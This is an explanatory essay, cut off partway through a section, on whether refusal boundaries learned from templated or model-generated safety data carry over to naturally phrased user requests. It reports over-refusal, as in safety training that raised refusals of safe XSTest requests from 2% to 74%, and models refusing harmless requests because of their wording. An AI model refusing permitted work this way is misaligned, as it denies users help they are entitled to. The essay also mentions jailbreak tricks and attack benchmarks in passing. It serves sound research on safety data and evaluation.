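# Do refusal boundaries learned from templated examples hold for naturally phrased requests?

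## How models are taught what to refuse, and where the examples come from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer most requests and decline the rest. A company that offers a chatbot draws a policy line by setting down in writing which requests the model should decline, such as those for help with a burglary or instructions for a weapon. The model's refusal boundary is the line between the requests it answers in practice and those it declines. Developers try to make this boundary match the policy line by training the model on thousands of example requests, each paired with a label or a suitable answer. The model then has to generalise to requests that were not in the examples.

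Developers create many of the requests used to teach refusal from a list of policy categories. To produce these templated requests, they either fill in a fixed sentence pattern for each category or have another language model follow a single generation instruction. Natural requests are written by real users, with whatever context, typos, indirectness and mixed purposes they contain. A model trained on templated requests may learn their wording instead of the policy, and may then misjudge which natural requests to refuse.

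### From a written policy to a refusal

A language model gets its general abilities from training on a very large body of text. It learns to refuse later, in a stage called post-training. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) describes the data for that stage as pairs of instructions and outputs, which human annotators write or language models generate. According to the paper, most of these datasets remain proprietary, so outsiders know little about what they contain.

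*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. The developers assign every safety-related request to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. To produce these answers, the developers attach the specification to a request and have a model write its reasoning and an answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the specification and train on the request and answer alone, so the model has to learn to follow the specification without seeing it.

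The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each. Older refusal training rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. The newer method multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly prohibited answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little.

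Many operators add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as permitted or prohibited. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on one such classifier from the company Astroware AI, lists five uses for the label: allowing, blocking, logging, rerouting or escalating the request. Operators can update a guard without changing the chatbot. Developers also have to find or create the labelled requests that guards learn from.

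### Why developers generate requests

Real violations are scarce. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) reports that as few as one in 100,000 items violate some groups of policies, and that the practical limit for each group is roughly a thousand new labels a day. Violations can be more common in chatbot logs. In ToxicChat, a collection of 10,166 real exchanges with the Vicuna chatbot, 7.10% are toxic, according to von Recum and colleagues' review of existing datasets.

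Harmful requests in chat logs also tend to fall into a few categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, drew harmful requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public dataset of chatbot conversations. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation dominated the pool so heavily that the researchers capped each category at 25 prompts, and they took 132 of their 200 prompts from an existing benchmark instead. A developer who needs a few hundred requests about counterfeit goods may find very few in logs like these.

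Examples are harder to find for a new policy, because there is no user traffic to draw them from yet. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organisation with its own rules on how an assistant should discuss competitors, for which hardly any ready-made data exists. Even for a standard risk such as child safety, the IBM team found a public dataset with fewer than ten samples. Because human-written data is expensive, they built a tool that turns a policy file into training requests.

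Privacy also limits access to real requests. Yuan and colleagues could test their models on about 9,000 anonymised requests that users had sent to ChatGPT, but few researchers outside companies that run such systems have comparable data.

### One pipeline, step by step

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) documents a current pipeline in unusual detail, including the text of the instructions. The pipeline produces a test set, DiagSafe, not training data.

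The researchers, from Tencent and Beijing Normal University, extracted 204 provisions from public safety rules in several jurisdictions. A language model merged these into a tree of categories, which safety experts then revised. The tree has 11 broad categories, 34 narrower ones and 84 labels at the lowest level. For example, theft is a label under property and economic crimes, which falls under violent and illegal activities. Each label has a written specification that gives a definition, guiding principles, and the behaviours that are violations and those that are allowed.

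The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then receives a label and its specification, with instructions to write ten requests. Two should be easy, meaning plain harmful questions. Three should use one trick for getting around refusals, such as role play, and five should combine two or three tricks. Half are single messages and half are conversations of several turns. The requests should also resemble what users ask and avoid academic or vague wording.

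Quality control is also automatic. A language model checks each request against its label, assigns it one of three grades, and rewrites any request that gets the lowest grade, "poor". The request keeps the label it was written for, whereas in ordinary moderation the request exists first and someone then decides whether it is acceptable.

Human reviewers checked a sample of four requests per label and judged that answering 324 of the 336 would, or at least could, produce content that the specification prohibits. They did not assess whether anyone would phrase the requests that way; the pipeline relies on the generator's instructions and the automatic inspector for that. The inspector is also instructed to rate a request as poor when its intent is barely discernible, and to rewrite it until a judge can decide the case. Test items need to be decidable, but people do send requests whose purpose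 is hard to make out, and the rewriting removes them.

Several training sets were generated in similar ways. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Their generator moves from topic to subtopic to "intent point", then writes a request in the voice of one of 38 personas, which range from moderate to radical. A filter rejects near-duplicates. Each request is labelled according to its persona's group, and every group's label is some form of "harmful". This produced 40,293 harmful training requests. The researchers then instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse each request, used a guard model to confirm that the response was a refusal, and trained Qwen3-8B to give such refusals without the instruction.

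Guard models show a similar pattern. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reports that its purpose-built benchmarks follow the same four-stage pipeline as its training data, but with different prompting templates and a stricter vote on labels. *Shieldstral* (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmless texts into violations of a chosen category. The categories form a tree with 73 at the lowest level, and a rewritten text also counts as a violation of every category above its own.

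Some developers do not take an example's label directly from its category. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, gave a generator the policy of the gaming platform Roblox but had other models judge each resulting exchange afresh. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. Its generator wrote 15 dialogues for each combination of persona, scenario and intended verdict, adding typos when asked, and a grader compared each dialogue with the intended verdict. Of a possible 60,000 dialogues, 46,623 remained. The scenario instructions also told the model to avoid grey areas.

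### From templated to natural

Training requests vary in how closely they resemble what a user would type, and those built from fixed sentence patterns resemble it least. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers wanted training requests in the imperative style of a particular set of harmful prompts, with openings that translate as "Write how..." and "Give a method...". A content filter blocked 90% of their generation requests, so they used templates instead. Safety filtering can thus push the makers of safety data towards the least natural kind of example, although synthetic rows made up only 4.9% of the training pool in this case.

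Model-generated requests come next, and they vary more in vocabulary than a fixed pattern does. Human-written test items are closer to natural requests, though their writers are usually professionals trying to provoke a failure. The Roblox team's evaluation set, for instance, comes from staff simulating attacks. Logged requests are the most natural. These categories overlap. For example, a language model generated AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, by imitating examples that its creators had written by hand.

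A policy might allow help with opening a lock when the user owns it or has permission, and prohibit help with getting into other people's property. Here are invented examples of how one mild question might be worded at each point of the scale.

| Origin | A question about a locked filing cabinet |
|---|---|
| Fixed sentence pattern | Write how to open a colleague's locked filing cabinet without permission. |
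| Generated by a language model | What are the most effective methods for gaining access to a coworker's locked filing cabinet without their knowledge? |
| Human-written test item | My boss keeps the reviews in a locked filing cabinet. How do I get in while she's at lunch? |
| Logged from a user | ok so dave has the key to the cabinet in the back office and hes off til monday, need the invoices TODAY, any way to get it open w/out wrecking it |

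The versions differ in spelling and tone, but also in whether they mention permission, which affects how the policy applies. The top two state that permission is missing. The last does not mention it, and a sensible reader would probably guess that the user is entitled to the invoices. A model that refuses the first version and answers the last may therefore be applying the policy correctly. This problem arises constantly when comparing templated and natural data, because real users leave out the facts that a generator includes to make the label clear.

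### Two errors, and why one figure hides them

A model can go wrong in two directions. A false refusal is declining a request that the policy permits (many papers say over-refusal). A missed violation is answering a request that the policy prohibits. Each has its own rate: false refusals as a share F of all permitted requests, and missed violations as a share M of all prohibited ones. If prohibited requests make up a fraction p of the total, then

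accuracy = 1 − [(1 − p) × F + p × M].

Filters with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they refuse safe requests (F) and answer unsafe ones (M). XSTest, a common test for false refusals, has 250 safe requests, many containing dangerous-sounding words, and 200 unsafe ones. A filter that refuses 90 of the safe requests and all the unsafe ones is right on 360 of 450, or 80%. A filter that answers all the safe requests and 90 of the unsafe ones is also 80% accurate, but its errors would worry the policy team rather than frustrate users.

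The share of items that violate the policy, p, matters just as much. In ToxicChat, 7.10% of exchanges are toxic, so a filter that lets everything through is 92.9% accurate. If only one item in 100,000 violates the policy, a filter with a 1% false refusal rate wrongly blocks about 10,000 items in every million and catches at most ten violations.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse many safe ones. After López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their refusal data alone, its average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals of the safe requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Benchmarks that contain only harmful requests cannot measure these false refusals. DiagSafe has the same limitation, since it consists essentially of prohibited requests. Li and colleagues get some indication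 of false refusals by scoring usefulness separately. The open model GPT-OSS-120B gave few unsafe answers but also scored low on usefulness, which they read as a possible sign of blanket refusal.

### What changes when the requests change

Distribution shift is a difference between the requests a model was trained or tested on and those it later receives. The term covers changes that need different remedies. The wording may change while the policy stays the same, as when users ask about the filing cabinet in their own words, or the policy may change, so that the same request should get a different answer.

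Refusal policies change over time. OpenAI formerly had its models refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing, as well as requests that too closely resembled them. Under the revised policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the decision depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a question about car thieves' usual methods may now get a broad overview. Policies also differ between products. Nandwana and colleagues point out that content about dating may suit an adult service but not one for minors. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on another guard model, treats the definition of unsafe as a product decision and advises operators with a different policy to relabel the data and retrain. A guard may therefore do badly on another organisation's dataset because the two organisations disagree about what to prohibit, and not only because the phrasing is unfamiliar.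 The mix of topics may also differ, which can change both error rates even if the model's decision on every individual request stays the same.

OpenAI's paper illustrates the effect of wording with two requests for the same technical details of an electrical circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering specification but refused the one that opens by asking how to light the material at a distance. The company chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

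In the notation of López-Ávila and colleagues, T(x) is the policy's verdict on a request x, 1 for refuse and 0 for answer, and B(x) is the probability that the model refuses it. Suppose a templated request x and a natural request x′ ask for the same thing in the same circumstances, so that T(x) = T(x′). For the refusal boundary to hold, B must stay close to T under both phrasings, for permitted and prohibited requests alike. It isn't enough for B(x′) to be close to B(x), because a model that refuses both versions of a harmless question is consistent but wrong both times.

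## Why a model can learn the wording instead of the policy

Usually more than one rule fits the labels in a training set. Suppose every training request about break-ins opens with the same few words. A model could match the labels by recognising requests for help with a break-in, or by recognising the opening. The two rules give different results only when somebody words a break-in request differently, or uses the same opening to ask about baking bread.

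### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the policy is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

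Testing on new pictures with the same layout could not have exposed the problem, because all three rules pass that test. Developers often test safety data the same way, by generating one pool of requests and splitting it at random into training and test sets.

Geirhos and colleagues give reasons to doubt that training tends to find the intended rule. A classifier needs only some feature that separates the classes, and once a simple one works, the usual training objective does little to push the model towards another. The optimisation methods also tend to produce simple functions. The opening of a sentence is a very simple feature, whereas harm depends on who is asking, what for and with whose permission. More data from the same source doesn't help, because the extra examples contain the same regularity.

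### A worked example

In a hypothetical training set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, all the harmful requests and 25 of the harmless ones open with the frame "Give me step-by-step instructions for". The rule "refuse if the frame appears" correctly classifies all 500 harmful requests and 475 of the harmless ones, an accuracy of 97.5%.

Real users write differently. Suppose 10% of their harmful requests use the frame, and 20% of their harmless ones, since people also ask for steps when they want a recipe or a repair guide. The rule would then catch 10% of violations and refuse 20% of harmless requests. Refusing 20% of all requests at random would catch twice as many violations while refusing the same share of harmless requests. If 7.1% of requests are harmful, the share of toxic exchanges in ToxicChat, the rule would refuse about 7 of the 71 harmful requests in every 1,000 and 186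 of the 929 harmless ones.

The 25 harmless requests in the frame do count against this rule, and a model that trains for long enough may learn to treat them correctly. But that need not lead it to the policy:

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Natural harmful requests refused | Natural harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the frame appears | 97.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Refuse if the frame appears and the request is harmful | 100% | 10% | 0% |
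| Refuse if the request is harmful | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The middle rule fits every training example and still misses nine violations in ten. Nothing in the data counts against it, because the set has no harmful request without the frame. So the two kinds of error need different repairs. Harmless requests in the frame teach a model not to refuse on the frame alone, which reduces false refusals. Only harmful requests in other wordings can teach it that the frame isn't required. (Where the shortcut is harmless wording inside harmful examples, like "step-by-step" here, it goes by the name of refusal trigger.)

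### What learning theory guarantees

There is a standard result on how badly a rule can do when the data changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that learns from one source of data and then has to work on another. With templated requests as the old data and natural requests as the new, their bound for a refusal rule h is

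error of h on natural requests ≤ error of h on templated requests + ½d + λ.

The error on templated requests is what a developer measures with an ordinary test set.

The divergence d measures how much templated and natural requests differ, using only the rules the model can learn. Any two of those rules disagree on some fraction of templated requests and some fraction of natural ones. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½d.

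The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on templated and natural requests. It is large if the training labels follow a different policy from the one in force. It also grows if natural requests leave out facts the policy depends on, because then even the best rule has to guess. If λ is large, training on templated requests can't be expected to produce a good rule, however well the training goes.

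The worked example assumes that half of the natural requests are harmful, as in training, and that the model can learn only the frame rule or the policy rule. The two rules disagree on 2.5% of templated requests. On natural requests, they disagree on about 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones, or 55% overall. Half the divergence is the difference between these two rates, 52.5 percentage points, and λ is zero because the policy rule is always right. For the frame rule, the bound is 2.5 + 52.5 + 0 = 55%, which is exactly its error rate on natural requests. For the policy rule, the bound is 52.5%, even though that rule makes no errors.

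The bound therefore allows for the model to fail but doesn't predict that it will. It limits how badly the worst rule allowed by the training data can fail, but it doesn't show which rule the model learned.

Measuring d for a real system doesn't solve this problem. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If it separates them perfectly, the estimate reaches its maximum of 2. The bound uses half the estimate, which is then an error rate of 100%, so it rules nothing out. Templated and natural requests are probably easy to separate by typos and punctuation alone, but those differences don't harm a refusal rule that doesn't depend on them. Only a test on unfamiliar sources can show whether safety classifiers rely on such features to identify a dataset.

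### Earlier cases in language processing

Researchers working on other language tasks ran into the same difficulty in 2018 and 2019. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the scores are outdated, but the experimental designs have aged better.

One of the tasks was natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build the large datasets, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the label came before the text, as it does with generated safety requests.

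In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, an approach now known as a partial-input test. Without the premise, the task should be close to impossible. On SNLI, the older of the two datasets, the classifier scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%.

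The clues, which the researchers called annotation artifacts, came from the workers' habits. Workers tended to use "nobody" or "never" when asked for a contradiction, and to add a purpose when asked for something that might be true. Some habits seem to have come from the instructions. The single example in SNLI's guidelines turned dogs into "animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of implied hypotheses. A generation prompt with one worked example could plausibly produce similar patterns across thousands of safety requests.

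A full model doesn't necessarily rely on a clue just because it is in the data. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This gap is consistent with reliance on artifacts, though some of the hard items may be difficult for other reasons. Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because once the contradictions containing "no" are gone, the word occurs mostly under the other two labels and becomes a clue to those.

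Replacing the crowd workers with language models didn't remove the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the partial-input test on inference data from three language models and again found that the label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's data also did much better on the other models' data than on the human-written SNLI, which suggests that the models leave similar artifacts. If the same is true of safety data, testing a filter on requests from a second model may be a weaker check than it seems.

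*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models assume that a premise implies any hypothesis whose words all occur in it. This rule usually works in MultiNLI, where the training set has 2,158 pairs with such overlap in which the premise implies the hypothesis and only 261 in which it doesn't. The paper's test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 templates, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply that the doctor paid the actor.

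BERT, then among the strongest models, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, it scored between 95% and 99%, depending on the type of overlap. Where the shortcut fails, it scored between 4% and 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their accuracy was about the same whichever answer was correct, so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain why BERT's errors were concentrated where the shortcut fails.

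McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of its size, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. When they repeated the experiment with some templates held back, BERT handled several of the missing patterns well but scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis. The added data still contained passive sentences that don't imply it, and BERT had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to answer "no" to every passive sentence. A developer who tries to fix false refusals by adding harmless requests in one new pattern also risks teaching the model a new shortcut.

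HANS trains on human-written text and tests on templates. For refusals, the reverse case matters, where a model trains on generated data and is then used by real people. Herzig and Berant (2019) studied this case in *Don't paraphrase, detect!*, using semantic parsers, which turn a question into a database query. The usual way to build a parser without user data starts with a grammar that generates queries paired with stilted sentences, such as "river that traverses california and that has the largest length". Crowd workers rephrase the sentences, and the parser trains on the rephrased versions.

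On real questions about US geography, a parser trained this way was 61.9% accurate, compared with 86.3% for one trained on real questions. On questions about academic papers, the figures were 40.8% and 83.4%. All the parsers scored above 80% on held-out data of the kind they were trained on.

Herzig and Berant then measured how much of the loss came from wording. They took the queries behind the real questions, had 12 graduate students rephrase the grammar's sentences for those queries, and trained on the result, so any remaining gap had to come from language alone. The gap was 8.6 points for geography and 9.9 for papers, even though the students had instructions to move well away from the original phrasing. People who had seen the grammar's sentence still wrote "What river that traverses California has the largest length?", where a real user had typed "What is the longest river in California?"

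So wording accounts for roughly a third of the loss in one domain and under a quarter in the other. Most of the rest comes from the kinds of questions the grammar generated. Negation appeared in 55% of the generated geography examples and 1% of the real ones, and about a quarter of the real geography questions had a structure that was missing from the generated set. The parser got 11% of those questions right, compared with 79% of the others. A refusal boundary could likewise fail on natural requests because the templates never covered the situations people are in, and not only because the phrasing differs.

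### What pretraining changed

The parsers and most of the early inference models learned nearly everything from their task data. Current models are pretrained on a large part of the internet before safety training, and there is good evidence that this pretraining matters.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) retested models on HANS. A BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9% overall, which is about chance. The pretrained version, trained on the task for longer than usual, scored 62.5%. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with about ten times as much pretraining text, scored 77.1%.

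MultiNLI contains 727 examples, out of 393,000, in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the answer is "no". To find out where the gain came from, Tu and colleagues removed such high-overlap counterexamples in growing numbers. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were back near chance, while removing the same number of examples at random made no difference. Pretraining had made the models much better at learning from a few counterexamples, but they still needed some. On a second test, of paraphrases with swapped words, pretraining barely helped, probably because those sentences are longer and more complex and the training data had too few counterexamples.

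Other experiments removed the counterexamples to see which rule a model follows when two fit equally well. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained RoBERTa models on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. The models favoured the grammatical rule only after abundant pretraining. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples into the prompts of two GPT-3 models. On inference and question answering, the base model tended to rely on surface features such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version tended to rely on meaning. Neither model showed a clear preference on CivilComments, the dataset closest to content moderation, which contains online comments labelled for toxicity.

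### The case for a concept already in place

These results support a serious objection to the worry that a model will learn the wording instead of the policy. A model trained on millions of pages about crime, poison and fraud presumably represents harm in some form before anyone teaches it to refuse. Safety training then only has to link that existing concept to refusal, rather than build the concept from 500 examples. A few templates may be enough for that, just as a person who already knows what burglary is needs only one example to understand a rule against helping with it.

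*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks simple enough to solve exactly. Each feature in such a network carries a penalty, and fine-tuning leads to the solution that fits the new training data with the lowest total penalty. Under some starting conditions, pretraining lowers the penalty on the features it used, so the network reuses them, but under others it doesn't affect which solution the network reaches. The theory shows that fine-tuning can draw on features the model already has, but it doesn't settle which case applies to a chatbot.

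*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that models also represent the concept of harmfulness. It identifies separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's internal activations, meaning patterns of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken while the model runs. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing the judgement of harm. A detector built on the harmfulness signal did about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated guard model, or better.

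But Zhao and colleagues also report that a model may refuse a request it internally judges harmless, and that this internal judgment is more robust across varied inputs than the decision to refuse. A model can therefore represent the concept of harm even when its refusal boundary doesn't match it.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *False Sense of Security*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of seven open models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections that weren't in their training data.

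Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Across three models, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless sentences, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, which shows that these probes, trained on real activations, had learned the frame rule from the worked example.

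The models may still have a concept of harm. A probe uses whatever separates its training data, and here the harmful and ordinary requests also differed in style. The finding counts against the narrower claim that a classifier with access to a model's concepts will use the right one by default.

The same confusion can affect the search for concepts in a model's activations. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a typical method. It averages a model's activations over 450 harmful AdvBench prompts, subtracts the average over 450 harmless prompts in Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and treats the result as the refusal direction. That result also includes any consistent difference in style between the two sets of prompts. In the worked example, if harm and the frame each added a fixed amount to the activations, the result would contain all of the harm component and 95%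 of the frame component.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the label equally well, networks favour the one that was easiest to extract before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a 2021 result by Lovering and colleagues, who found that a feature's influence depends on how easy it is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the new training data gives for it. Pretraining makes harm easier to extract, but a fixed opening phrase is easy to extract even without pretraining.

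*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of how these two forces trade off, though it doesn't study refusals. In its task, models choose a ship for a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which both rules led to the same choice. When tested on cases where the rules conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model first trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, and then on the same kind of examples, made the profit-seeking choice 92% of the time. Earlier training on documents can therefore determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples, which supports the objection.

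The effect was fragile. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. The model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so a model's ability to recite a policy is poor evidence that it applies the policy. Rules that the model had read about but never seen in the example decisions transferred only partly. It followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without the charter documents. In refusal training, a small number of good examples might likewise be enough to make a model apply a concept it already has, and a small number of badly chosen ones might stop it from doing so.

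### What each view predicts

Whether a model has learned the policy or only the wording, it should score high on fresh requests from the generator that made the training data, so those scores can't show which it learned. The two predictions differ for other requests, including the contrast pairs in the table. Each pair consists of two requests that are worded almost alike but fall on opposite sides of the policy line.

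| Change or observation | If the model learned the wording | If the templates pointed to a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Put a harmless request into the training frame | Refusals rise | Little change |
| Take a prohibited request out of the frame | More answers get through | Little change |
| Train on natural wordings of the same requests | Errors on natural requests fall sharply | Little change |
| Add contrast pairs to the training data | Large gain | Small gain |
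| Use a better pretrained model with the same data | Small gain | Errors shrink |
| Where the remaining errors lie | They follow resemblance to the templates | They cluster where the policy is hard to apply |

Few models will match the same column in every row. A model following the middle rule in the worked example would pass the test in the top row but fail the one below it. A model may also have a firm concept of weapons but rely only on surface cues for a company's rules on discussing competitors, a subject its pretraining covered much less.

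A drop in accuracy between templated and natural requests is not enough to decide between the two views, because the requests may differ in more than wording. Deciding between them requires a design like Herzig and Berant's that holds the request and its circumstances fixed and varies only the language.

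## How generated safety requests differ from what people write

Models learn shortcuts from regularities in their training data, so an easy way to start looking for shortcuts is to examine the data without training anything. Researchers who audit safety datasets count phrases, measure how similar the requests are to one another, and check which features occur with which labels. They can then compare the results with logs of real conversations.

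### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, audited the 520 harmful test requests in AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. They first listed the most frequent single words, word pairs and three-word sequences in the combined text, leaving out function words and instruction verbs such as "write" and "create". Phrases like "steal sensitive information", "commit identity theft", "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions", which they call triggering cues, dominate the lists. Some cues are alarming in themselves, while others consist of neutral words and sound bad only inside a harmful request. A model trained on data like this could learn to treat those neutral phrases as reasons to refuse.

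They measured repetition with a small language model that turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A request counts as duplicated at a given threshold if its similarity to at least one other request in the set reaches that threshold. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on equally large random samples of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

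The model-written requests in AdvBench are much more repetitive than the human-written ones in HarmBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests are unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. Over 45% of AdvBench requests still have a near-duplicate in the set at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% do at 0.99. In HarmBench, 16% of requests are duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its maths sample. Using a language model to write the requests is a plausible cause of the difference, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

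The 11% figure counts only requests that have no near-duplicate, so AdvBench contains more than 57 different requests. If ten requests all ask for an identity theft tutorial, all ten are excluded, although one would be worth keeping. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group at a threshold of 0.9, they had 207 left. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) kept 360 AdvBench requests after removing duplicates at 0.85. The lower threshold should have removed more, so the two teams presumably used different embedding models or grouping rules. AdvBench is repetitive by either count, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the method.

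The maths problems are also an imperfect comparison, because each tells a small story with names and quantities, which leaves more room for variation than a one-line request does. Golchin and Wetter consider the comparison lenient, since a maths dataset doesn't need much variety. Harmful requests from real users would make a better comparison, but the audit doesn't include any, so Golchin and Wetter support their claim that real attackers rarely use such overt language with argument rather than measurement.

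### Combinations that never occur

Repeated wording is a problem for training only if it goes with one label more than the other. AdvBench can't show whether it does, because every request in it is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two datasets that developers use to train guard models, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, in which each answer has one label for whether it refuses and another for whether it is harmful. These are the counts for answers to harmful requests:

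| Answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |

WildGuardMix has no refusing answers labelled harmful, and GR-Train has hardly any, probably because of how developers collect answers. They often get harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training. Neither kind of model is likely to produce many answers that apologise and then give the instructions anyway.

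A guard could therefore do well on this data by looking for an apology. The rule "harmless if the answer refuses, harmful otherwise" gives the correct label for 89% of these WildGuardMix answers and 93% of those in GR-Train. A guard could also learn to recognise harmful content but let any refusal wording override it. This rule would fit the WildGuardMix answers as well as the correct one, because none of them combine refusal wording with harmful content. It resembles the middle rule in the worked example, which fitted every training example but failed on natural requests.

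Aegis2, another guard dataset, adds 5,200 synthetic safe answers. Some refuse outright, while others offer different help, explain the danger or change the subject. They weaken the link between refusal wording and safe labels by giving the guard many safe examples that don't sound like a standard refusal. The addition doesn't include harmful answers with refusal wording.

Developers can also check whether the length, grammar or vocabulary of requests predicts their label. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests generated by Claude Opus 4.6, each 12–14 words long and phrased as a direct command such as "Create a script". Few users write like that, but both halves of each pair follow the same limits and share sensitive keywords, so these features are poor predictors of the label. Natural requests can still differ in superficial ways that predict the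 label, for instance if a developer takes all the harmful examples from one forum and all the harmless ones from another.

### What people ask: the WildChat logs

Much of the public evidence on natural requests comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The team offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public web page, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to have their chats collected and published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected just over a million conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 internet addresses. Users switch languages and change the subject partway through. They also often don't say what they want, as in "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975".

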